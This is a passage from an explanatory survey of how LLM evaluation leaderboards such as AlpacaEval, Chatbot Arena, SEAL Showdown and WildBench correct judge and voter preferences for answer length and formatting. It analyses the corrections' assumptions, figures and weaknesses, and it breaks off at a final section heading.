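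Because φ is different for each model, two models that write equally long answers can get very different corrections. An earlier version of GPT-4 averaged 1,365 characters and rose from 23.6% to 38.1%, while the small open model Guanaco 7B averaged 1,364 and stayed at 2.9%. A low score leaves less room for a gain in percentage points, but the same shift in log-odds that GPT-4 received would still have roughly doubled Guanaco's score. Guanaco's unchanged score is reasonable if length had no influence on its results. However, readers can't calculate a model's correction from its average length, as they could with a fixed penalty per 500 characters.

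Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. The first averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Their scores had correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 with Chatbot Arena, and both changed more than the regression's scores when a model gave longer or shorter answers.

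However, the regression was more vulnerable than simple division to one kind of cheating. A developer could cut every poor answer to a few characters and leave the good ones at about the baseline's length. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and remove them. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Dividing by length gave this cheat only 3.6 points. The correction did not end gaming in general either. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, an entry with no real content in its answers has the highest corrected score in the official results.

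### Is length a bias or a sign of quality?

The main objection to the regression is that it has no information about the content of the answers. If a model does better on the prompts where it writes more, the regression attributes some of that success to φ and removes it with the length term, even if the extra text was useful.

LMSYS tested two instructions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and suggests that detailed answers may simply be more helpful. Telling the model to be chatty raised its average answer length from 328 tokens to 361, but its win rate on Arena-Hard rose only from 23.2% to 23.9%. Telling it to explain things thoroughly raised the average to 421 tokens and the win rate to 29.9%.

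Dubois and colleagues concede that their method assumes users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. They defend it by arguing that the corrected ranking is closer to human votes on Chatbot Arena and harder to manipulate. The closer match suggests that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, overrated length compared with the voters. Voters could reward length too, and if the judge had given it only as much credit as they did, removing that credit should have made the match worse. But a correlation between rankings can't show whether particular models lost credit for content that their users wanted.

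In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the prompt. It usually grows with length.

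To test this, they compared altered GPT-4 answers with ordinary ones. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost, so the judge evidently wasn't rewarding length alone. When the instructions asked only for more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. These results don't prove that quality is a sum of two parts. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, because an irrelevant fact can be as unpredictable as a relevant one.

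AdapAlpaca, an alternative to the regression, compares each of the tested model's answers with a baseline answer of similar length instead of correcting the score afterwards. GPT-4 wrote five sets of these reference answers, the first with up to 200 words per answer, the next with 200–400, and so on up to 1,000. For a 500-word answer, AdapAlpaca uses the reference of 400–600 words.

Hu and colleagues had people compare three kinds of GPT-4 answers, first with AlpacaEval's usual baseline answers and then with references of matching length. The GPT-4 answers were either concise, detailed, or written under a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

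| GPT-4's answers | People, usual baseline | Corrected win rate | People, matched lengths | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People's verdicts at matched lengths are the better standard for judging the corrected win rate. Against those, the corrected rate is off by about 6, 2 and 10 points, while AdapAlpaca is never off by much more than one. Hu and colleagues instead compare the second column with the first, find gaps of 7 to 24 points, and conclude that the corrected rate is unreliable. That comparison is unfair because the corrected rate is meant to differ from a verdict on answers of unequal length.

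The last row counts most against the regression. People preferred those answers to the baseline's even when the lengths matched, so the prompt had improved something besides length, yet the corrected rate showed no advantage for them. This is good evidence that the regression can remove quality along with length, although it comes from three sets of answers by one model.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that AdapAlpaca may change an answer's quality by forcing it to a given length. If GPT-4 stretches a reference answer to a simple question to 900 words, the result may be padded and too easy to beat. Like the regression, matching lengths also removes some of the credit for extra information. People gave the concise answers a win rate of 10.8% against the usual baseline and 29.6% against short references, and some of that difference is presumably useful material that the concise answers lacked.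 AdapAlpaca therefore measures how well a model uses a given amount of text, which is not quite the same as measuring which answer a user would prefer.

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check how much of the benefit of training comes from longer answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and tends to make answers longer. For three sizes of the open model Tülu 2, the gain in win rate from DPO was between a sixth and a third smaller on AdapAlpaca than on uncorrected AlpacaEval.

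In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared excellent texts with weaker ones and chose the excellent text 70.3% of the time. The excellent text was nearly always longer. When the researchers produced new versions in which the weaker text was longer, the figure dropped to 43.7%. Much of the preference was clearly associated with length, but the researchers note that the lengthened texts may also have contained more useful analysis.

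*Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured what models leave out when they learn that a user likes short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its median answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. A reader who needed one of the missing points would have been better off with the long answer. But the model dropped more than four-fifths of its words and only about a fifth of the critical points it had been including, so most of the text it cut was less important.

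*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how completeness can be mistaken for length bias. Within a single question, all six judge models gave longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet a group of answer sheets averaging about 520 characters per answer scored no better overall than a group averaging about 230. The longer answers to a given question covered more of the rubric, while a generally wordier style did not raise scores. A regression using only length and score within each question would have found a strong length effect and removed credit that the answers deserved.

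The correction is therefore easier to defend when a model is wordy whatever the question than when it writes more because a question needs a longer answer. On AlpacaEval's simple prompts, extra length probably comes more from habit than from need, but that would not be true of a benchmark of medical or legal questions.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval no longer ranks the leading models. According to Klu, the official leaderboard last changed on December 27, 2024. The standard judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, is no longer available either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two shutdown dates for it, March 26 and October 23, 2026. Klu reports that AlpacaEval's maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025. But scores from different judges aren't comparable, and OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

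The prompts are still in use. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) used them to compare 15 models with the baseline, with GPT-4o judging each pair of answers in both orders. They discarded 58.3% of the comparisons because the verdict changed with the order. When a judge has so little preference between two answers, a slight bias toward length can decide the result.

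The corrected win rate is still used mainly in research on training methods for small open models. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) use it as their primary measure on AlpacaEval 2, and *AdaDPO* (2026) reports it beside the raw rate. Which method looks best can depend on which rate is used. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared ten methods on the same Llama 3 model. DPO had the highest raw win rate, 47.5%, just ahead of a variant called SimPO with 47.4%. SimPO's answers were about 7% shorter, and its corrected rate was 51.9%, compared with 48.2% for DPO.

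Such gains may not carry over well to other tests. *LSC-DPO* re-tested a set of published models on Arena-Hard with newer judging set-ups, and every model trained on preferences scored below the version without that training. The paper then kept AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, where the same methods look better, as its main tests. But the result is at least as good a reason to doubt the gains on AlpacaEval as to rely less on Arena-Hard.

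Some newer benchmarks include the same kind of correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the second version of Arena-Hard, which can include answer length as a feature in its Bradley–Terry model. This adjusts the ranking for length without rerunning the judge.

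## Chatbot Arena: separating style from strength in human votes

AlpacaEval's regression corrects a judge model's verdicts. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, and now Arena) introduced a similar correction for human votes. As of November 18, 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 422 models using about 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

### From votes to scores

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers and learn which models wrote them only after voting. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, any votes they cast once they know the models don't count.

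Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes by logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses.

Since July 2025, Chatbot Arena has given less weight to pairings that appear often, because established models have had much longer to collect votes than new ones, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It also limits how many copies of a very common prompt can count, which removes about 10% of the votes, and drops conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering (under 4%). Models share a rank when the votes show no clear difference between them.

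### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced style control, describes two hypothetical models. One gives correct but terse answers, and the other gives long, attractively formatted answers that are weaker on substance. If voters like both about equally, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives them the same strength, although they are good at different things.

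Style control adds four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The last three come from Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for formatting. The prediction becomes

P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where β is a model's strength on the logarithmic scale, each z measures how much more of a feature the left answer has, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The regression estimates all the β and γ together. The leaderboard then ranks the models by β alone, which amounts to predicting votes between answers with identical style.

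Each z starts as a relative difference:

z = normalise[(f_left − f_right) / (f_left + f_right)]

Here f is the token count or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. Dividing by the sum gives 20 extra tokens much more weight in a short answer than in a long one. The relative difference is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula uses the absolute difference, so it treats the two pairs alike. The final normalisation puts the four features on a common scale so their coefficients can be compared.

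| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length has the largest effect, eight times that of lists. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, then an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The same difference in bold text gives an advantage of about 3 points.

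Adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, while adding formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a leaderboard that controlled only for formatting would wrongly attribute some of the effect of length to lists.

Models A and B from the earlier example show how the correction can reverse a ranking. A typically writes 4,000 characters and B 2,000, a relative difference of 0.33. Suppose the standard deviation of these differences is 0.3, which makes A's answers 1.11 standard deviations longer, and that A wins 55% of the votes. A's advantage in log-odds is 0.20, but with a length coefficient of 0.249, length accounts for 1.11 × 0.249 = 0.28. The corrected advantage is −0.08, so B is predicted to win 52% of the votes after the correction. The break-even penalty is a length coefficient of 0.18, above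 which B ranks first.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, but Arena uses one for all of them. This makes Arena's correction easier to predict, because two models that write equally long answers against the same opponents have their scores adjusted by the same amount. Using a single effect also assumes that length affects votes equally for every model and question.

The debate about whether AlpacaEval's length adjustment also removes differences in quality applies here too. LMSYS acknowledges that its evidence is observational and gives the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

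### Which models moved

The overall leader in August 2024 stayed first after the correction, but many models below it changed position. In the table, "both" means controlling for length and formatting together.

| Model | Overall: no control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts: no control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
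| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell the most after the correction. Without it, both had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a result that puzzled users who had found Claude better. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose to tie with ChatGPT-4o for first place. LMSYS's summary also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but the model moved up only one place on hard prompts and stayed sixth overall.

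Claude 3 Opus gained far more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model can gain a lot from controlling for a feature with a small coefficient if it uses that feature much less than its rivals do. Many models also had scores close to that of Claude 3 Opus, so a few points moved it past several of them.

### How the correction became the default

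Style control began as an option. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from early April 2025 still shows the uncontrolled rank first and the controlled rank in a second column. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both, while a preview of Grok 3 fell from second to fifth with style control. Style control evidently became the default between then and August 26, 2025, because the changelog for that day lists a planned return to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for the search leaderboard. No changelog entry records when the default changed.

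Arena made the exception for search because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. That is a sensible reason, but it also casts some doubt on using the same coefficients for every kind of chat. The effect of style on votes may differ as much between requests for poems and requests for medical explanations as it does between chat and search.

In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections to the regression. It had begun turning some one-to-one conversations into comparisons, and these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Each bias now has its own term, as length does. The changelog records no change to the four style features up to its entry of October 26, 2026, which concerns votes on images.

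The scores on the November 18, 2026 leaderboard appear to be style-controlled, although they aren't labeled that way. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks the results, describes the style-controlled table as the default view. In that table, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527.5 points in late October and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,508.7, close to their November leaderboard scores of 1,526 and 1,507. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control in a public dataset.

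The choice could easily affect the top rankings. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 5 points, Gemini 4 Neon by 8, Meta's Muse Wonder by 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 by 19. If length still sways voters as much as it did in 2025, a model whose answers are typically half a standard deviation longer than its rivals' would gain about 20 points without the correction, roughly the gap between first and fifth place.

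### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. It had entered a different version on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was tuned for conversation. Arena announced that the experimental version ranked second with 1,417 points, or fifth under style control. Many people thought this result was for the downloadable model.

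After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and promised to add the public version. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters. Arena also tightened its policies. The public version then came 32nd. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

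Style control moved the tuned version down three places, while the public version ranked thirty places lower. The correction accounted for some of the effect of long, heavily formatted answers. The rest of the gap must have come from qualities it doesn't measure, which could include a friendlier tone, more jokes or answers that were more useful in conversation. The main problem was that the model on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta had released, and no correction based on the answers could have revealed that.

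That month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested a correction that also accounted for emoji and tone. A judge model sorted each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. One very positive example answers a question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. A name would have been enough, but the reply runs to more than 200 words, with motorcycle emojis, anecdotes and a list of biographies.

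The experimental Maverick and Grok 3 fell in the ranking under the broader correction, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't control for other factors, so it includes any tendency for cheerful answers to be longer or to come from better models. In the regression, length still had the largest coefficient (0.238), followed by negative tone (−0.043). Emoji had almost no effect (−0.004), so the conspicuous emoji in Maverick's answers probably won it few votes by themselves.

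The public version of Maverick ranked 255th in November 2026. It fell mostly because of newer models, but it also ranked below both versions of Llama 3.1 405B (247th and 250th), which Meta had released the year before Maverick.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A company can also test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argue that this practice inflates Arena scores. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

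Scores rise under this practice even if the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the company picks the highest. Suppose each score has a standard error of 5 points, which is about right for a model with 4,400 votes. The best of 10 equal variants will on average score about 8 points too high, and the best of 50 about 11 points too high.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives almost the same figure, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It rejects the suggestion that private testing could add 100 points or more, because that number came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the amount of variation. It also points out that any gain from luck disappears as the published model collects new votes. Since September 2025, the leaderboard has labeled anonymously tested models "preliminary" until they have enough votes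 from after their release.

This is a good answer to the problem of luck, although even 11 points would have been enough to change the leader in November 2026. It doesn't deal with variants that really differ in how well they please voters, because the chosen variant's advantage will then persist through any number of new votes. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since it helps companies find their best models. But if voters overrate some aspect of style that the regression omits, the same process will favour the variant with the most of it.

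### SEAL Showdown and Polyrating

SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, collects votes during ordinary conversations. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers a second answer from another model chosen at random. It hides both models' names, and the user can prefer either answer or rate both as good or both as bad. Only publicly available models can appear, so a company couldn't repeat the Llama 4 substitution there.

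Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Its regression controls for differences in length, formatting and loading time, and for which model the user was already talking to. Unlike Arena, Scale AI uses the absolute difference in tokens, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one.

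Here the correction did change the leader. The table shows the ranks in September 2025.

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
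| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length correction. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the formatting correction, because it often returned plain text that looked worse in the application. The loading-time correction offset this gain.

Surprisingly, users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that they may have associated the wait with more careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could also explain the pattern. One possibility is that slow models often do think more carefully. The "Thinking" versions of Claude reason at length before they answer, which takes time and can improve the result. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove credit for better reasoning, much as controlling for length may remove credit for completeness.

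That matters for one of Scale AI's main findings, that extra thinking gave no consistent advantage. Part of the evidence is that the thinking versions dropped in rank under style control, as one would expect if the correction penalised them for being slow. More convincing are the direct comparisons, in which the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easy ones. Most Showdown prompts were everyday conversation, and only 12.4% involved coding and 4.0% reasoning.

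*Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) is a more general system. Like style control, it estimates the biases of human or model judges together with the ratings, but it also lets a model's rating vary by task. For example, a model could have an overall strength with separate adjustments for mathematics and writing, while all models share the same length effect.

Polyrating also starts from prior expectations about the ratings and adjusts them as votes arrive, which keeps a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. It can use existing benchmark scores too, and the Polyrating paper reports that this cut the cost of human evaluation by up to 41% for a new model and up to 77% for a new task. These savings would matter more to a small leaderboard than to one with millions of votes. The leaderboard's builder still has to decide which effects to remove.

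### One order for people who want different things

All these systems treat a model's strength as the same for every user, even when it varies by task, as in Polyrating. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (January 2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues object that users often want incompatible things, such as conciseness and thoroughness.

They imagine six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In a second population, tastes are more mixed, but every head-to-head comparison has the same result as in the first. The Bradley–Terry model uses only those results, so it ranks a, b and c as the top three in both populations. Those three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

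Suppose the six models differ only in length, with model a writing the longest answers and model f the shortest. The minority wants brief answers, but the three wordiest models top the leaderboard.

Style control wouldn't help this minority. The longer answer wins 60% of all votes, so the regression would attribute most of that advantage to length and give the six models nearly equal strengths. The corrected order would suit voters who don't care about length, but this population has none. If the split were 50–50, the length coefficient would be about zero, just as it would be if every voter were indifferent to length, so a small coefficient can hide strong disagreement.

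Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability, which requires that no more than 1/k of users prefer any one excluded model to all of the top k models on a leaderboard. The top three in the example fail because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, and the limit is a third. Replacing c with f would satisfy the condition. Their method builds the ranking in rounds, each time looking for models that suit users poorly served by the earlier choices.

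The experiment used simulated users based on Arena votes, with 20 models and 20 groups of users whose tastes matched the rankings for different kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry order broke the condition for the top four and top five models when tastes within each group were similar, and for the top five when they were moderately varied. It met the condition when tastes varied widely. The new rankings met it every time. The groups reflected types of prompt rather than preferences about length, so the experiment doesn't show how many Arena users want shorter answers than the leading models give.

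The method requires several votes from each user and control over which models that user compares, so Arena couldn't apply it to its existing votes. It also changes the meaning of a rank. If f moved up to second place to suit the 40%, a reader who wanted thorough answers might take it for the second-best choice when it is the worst of the six for that reader. Separate rankings for people who want brief answers and people who want detailed ones would be easier to use. But the same person may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to the next, so Arena would need to ask for the preferred length with every vote instead of once per voter.

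## WildBench: narrow wins by longer answers counted as ties

WildBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a judge model to compare two answers and rate the better one as slightly or much better. If a slightly better answer is more than K characters longer than the other, the win counts as a tie. Readers of the leaderboard can set K to choose how heavily to penalise length.

### Tasks, checklists and scores

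*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. Three models rated the difficulty of the requests, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest and kept 1,024 after human review. These requests average 978 characters, compared with 165 on AlpacaEval, and often set several conditions. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about a G20 summit, full of data and references to ancient Indian history.

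GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of 5–10 questions for each task, and people reviewed the checklists. The questions for the essay include whether it exceeds 1,200 words and whether it has the historical references.

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, uses the checklist as a guide, writes an analysis and then gives one overall verdict rather than adding up the ticks. The checklist questions therefore have no fixed weights, and the judge may give the same question more weight in one comparison than in another. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) instead has a model check each criterion separately and weights the criteria by importance. That makes a score easier to trace, although someone still has to justify the weights. Lin and colleagues report that checklists raised the correlation with Arena's human votes from 0.905 to 0.925 for one of their scores. They give 0.940 for the same score in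 their main results, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

That score, WB-Score, comes from marking each answer by itself from 1 to 10, subtracting 5 and doubling the result. The leaderboard then multiplies by ten, so an average mark of 8 becomes 60. WB-Score has no length rule.

Later leaderboards also split WB-Score into five task categories. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the total as a weighted average of the five. The totals on the September 2024 leaderboard fit weights of 1.25 each for coding and reasoning, 1 for maths and data analysis, 0.75 for information seeking and 0.5 for creative tasks. With these weights, DeepSeek-V2-Coder, a programming model, scored 45.7 and Mistral Nemo scored 44.4. Equal weights would have reversed their order, giving DeepSeek-V2-Coder 44.7 and Mistral Nemo 45.8.

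The length rule belongs to the other score, WB-Reward, which comes from the pairwise comparisons:

| Verdict on the tested model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Much better | +1 |
| Slightly better | +0.5 |
| Tie | 0 |
| Slightly worse | −0.5 |
| Much worse | −1 |

WildBench compares each model with three baselines of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. WB-Reward is the average score over all tasks and all three baselines, and the leaderboard multiplies it by 100. GPT-4o, for example, scored 1.5, 46.3 and 59.3 against the three, for an average of 35.7.

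Lin and colleagues use several baselines because results against a single one can be noisy and biased. The choice of baseline can change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Claude 3 Opus did better than Llama 3 70B against Claude 3 Haiku but worse against the other two baselines, and its overall score was slightly lower, at 20.1 to Llama's 21.0. On WB-Score, Claude 3 Opus was ahead, 63.1 to 60.4.

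### How the ranking changes with K

Suppose model A from the earlier example, which typically writes 4,000 characters, faces a single baseline that writes 2,400. A wins clearly on 20% of the tasks, wins slightly on 40%, loses slightly on 30% and loses clearly on 10%. Without the length rule, its reward is

0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 1 = +0.15

With K at 500, A's slight wins become ties because its answers are 1,600 characters longer. Its slight losses still count, since the baseline won those with shorter answers. The reward falls to 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = −0.05.

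The rule can also raise the score of a model that writes briefly, because it turns the baseline's slight wins into ties too. Suppose B, at 2,000 characters, wins clearly on 20% of the tasks, wins slightly on 30%, loses slightly on 40% and loses clearly on 10%. For C, at 1,500 characters, the figures are 10%, 30%, 50% and 10%.

| K | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (no length rule) | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 | A |
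| 1,000 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 | B |
| 500 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 | C |
| 200 | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.15 | B |

As K falls, B takes the lead, loses it to C and then regains it. The effect of a stricter rule depends on how far each model's length is from the baseline's and how many of its results are narrow, so it doesn't simply move models up in order of brevity. The changes are abrupt here because each model always writes the same amount. Real answers vary in length, so a real ranking would shift more gradually.

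Lin and colleagues tried K at 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and infinity, and recommended 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human votes. So 500 is the closest thing to a default, although the results in their main table don't use the length rule.

### Agreement with human votes

The differences that favor K = 500 are very small. Lin and colleagues compared 14 models' WB-Reward scores with their May 2024 Arena ratings for hard English prompts. The table's first two columns of figures use the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order.

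| Baseline | Top 6 models: no rule / K = 500 | All 14: no rule / K = 500 | Rank correlation, all 14: no rule / K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.984 / 0.984 | 0.973 / 0.976 | 0.978 / 0.974 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.974 / 0.992 | 0.961 / 0.973 | 0.965 / 0.969 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.985 / 0.973 | 0.974 / 0.976 | 0.982 / 0.974 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.976 / 0.977 | 0.965 / 0.969 | 0.965 / 0.961 |

With all three baselines, the rule raised one correlation by 0.003, lowered another by 0.004 and left the third unchanged. With or without it, WB-Reward disagreed with the human order on 4 of the 91 pairs of models. The rule helped most when the baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, and did some harm among the top six models when it was Claude 3 Haiku. Lin and colleagues take their result as a sign that the rule reduces length bias, but in these figures K = 500 barely differs from no rule.

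Fourteen models are too few to settle such questions. On the same 14, length correction lowered AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.960 to 0.924, whereas Dubois and colleagues had found that it raised the correlation over 38 models.

The human votes are also a doubtful standard for choosing a length penalty. The ratings predate Arena's style control, so they still reflect any preference the voters had for length. Average answer length alone correlated with the ratings at 0.55, though better models may simply have written more. Choosing K to match these votes reproduces the voters' taste in length instead of removing it. Lin and colleagues partly acknowledge this by suggesting a smaller K for readers who want concise answers and care less about matching Arena.

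WildBench agreed well with Arena. Among the top six models, WB-Reward had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena and WB-Score 0.95, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for AlpacaEval's corrected win rate. Across all 14 models, though, WB-Score's correlation of 0.94 was slightly below AlpacaEval's 0.95.

Lin and colleagues also argue that WildBench is robust to length bias because models with similar answer lengths ranked far apart. Llama 3 70B averaged 2,983 characters and came 5th, while Llama 2 70B averaged 2,965 and came 33rd. This shows that quality strongly affects the judge's decisions, but the two lengths are too close to show whether length affects them as well. Testing that would require a padding test.

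### A later rating with a larger effect

By September 2024, the leaderboard ranked models by a third measure, WB-Elo. Judging every pair among 50 models directly would have cost about $18,000, according to *WB-Elo Computation*, so the method reuses the individual marks, which cost $250. One model beats another on a task if its mark is at least 3 points higher, and anything closer is a tie. Each model starts with its Arena rating, or 1,000 if it has none, and these results then adjust the rating, so some agreement with Arena is built in.

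The leaderboard listed WB-Elo with and without length control. The top eight models were in the same order in both versions. Below them, length control moved GPT-4o mini, whose answers averaged 3,648 characters, from 12th to 18th. It moved DeepSeek-V2-Coder, whose answers averaged 2,580 characters, from about 21st to 11th. Arena's style control also lowered GPT-4o mini's rank.

It is unclear how the length control worked. The three-point margin already turns narrow wins into ties, whichever answer is longer, so the original rule would have little further effect. None of the documented steps for WB-Elo involves length.

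### Strengths and weaknesses of the rule

The tie rule is easier to explain than AlpacaEval's regression, because anyone with the verdict and the two lengths can work out a comparison's reward by hand. The rule also applies to close comparisons, where a mild length bias is most likely to matter. WildBench probably produces more narrow wins than necessary, because the judge is instructed to declare ties sparingly, and the rule restores some of the missing ties.

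The rule does not change clear wins, on the reasonable assumption that length alone rarely makes an answer look much better. But if a judge favors length enough to turn a slight win into a clear one, the longer answer keeps the full point.

A tie is also only a rough correction for a slight win. Suppose that in a share p of the affected comparisons the judge chose the wrong answer, and the shorter one was really slightly better. The correct average reward for the longer answers is then

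0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p = 0.5 − p

The uncorrected reward of 0.5 is too high by p. The rule gives 0, which is off by the difference between p and 0.5, so it is more accurate only if p is above 0.25. If the mistaken wins should have been ties, the threshold is 0.5. Correlations with Arena don't directly measure p. It may be low for the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, since those judges marked padding down. The rule would then mostly cancel wins that longer answers deserved.

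The sharp cutoff at K makes some results arbitrary. With K at 500, a slight win by an answer 500 characters longer earns half a point, but at 501 characters it earns nothing. A developer who knew roughly how long the baselines' answers were could add up to 500 characters to each answer and keep any benefit from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

WildBench uses the same K for every task, however long the answers need to be, whereas Arena's style control uses relative differences in length. When K is 500, a 650-character answer that narrowly beats a 200-character one keeps its half point, but a 6,600-character answer that narrowly beats a 6,000-character one loses it.

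A fixed K is a particular problem for WildBench's long requests. The G20 task asks for an essay of more than 1,200 words, and its checklist includes that condition. If a 1,250-word essay narrowly beats an 1,100-word one, the rule declares a tie because the winner is roughly 900 characters longer, even though only the winner meets the length requirement. The longer essay would keep its credit only if the judge considered the other essay's shortfall serious enough for a clear win.

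### Use in 2025 and 2026

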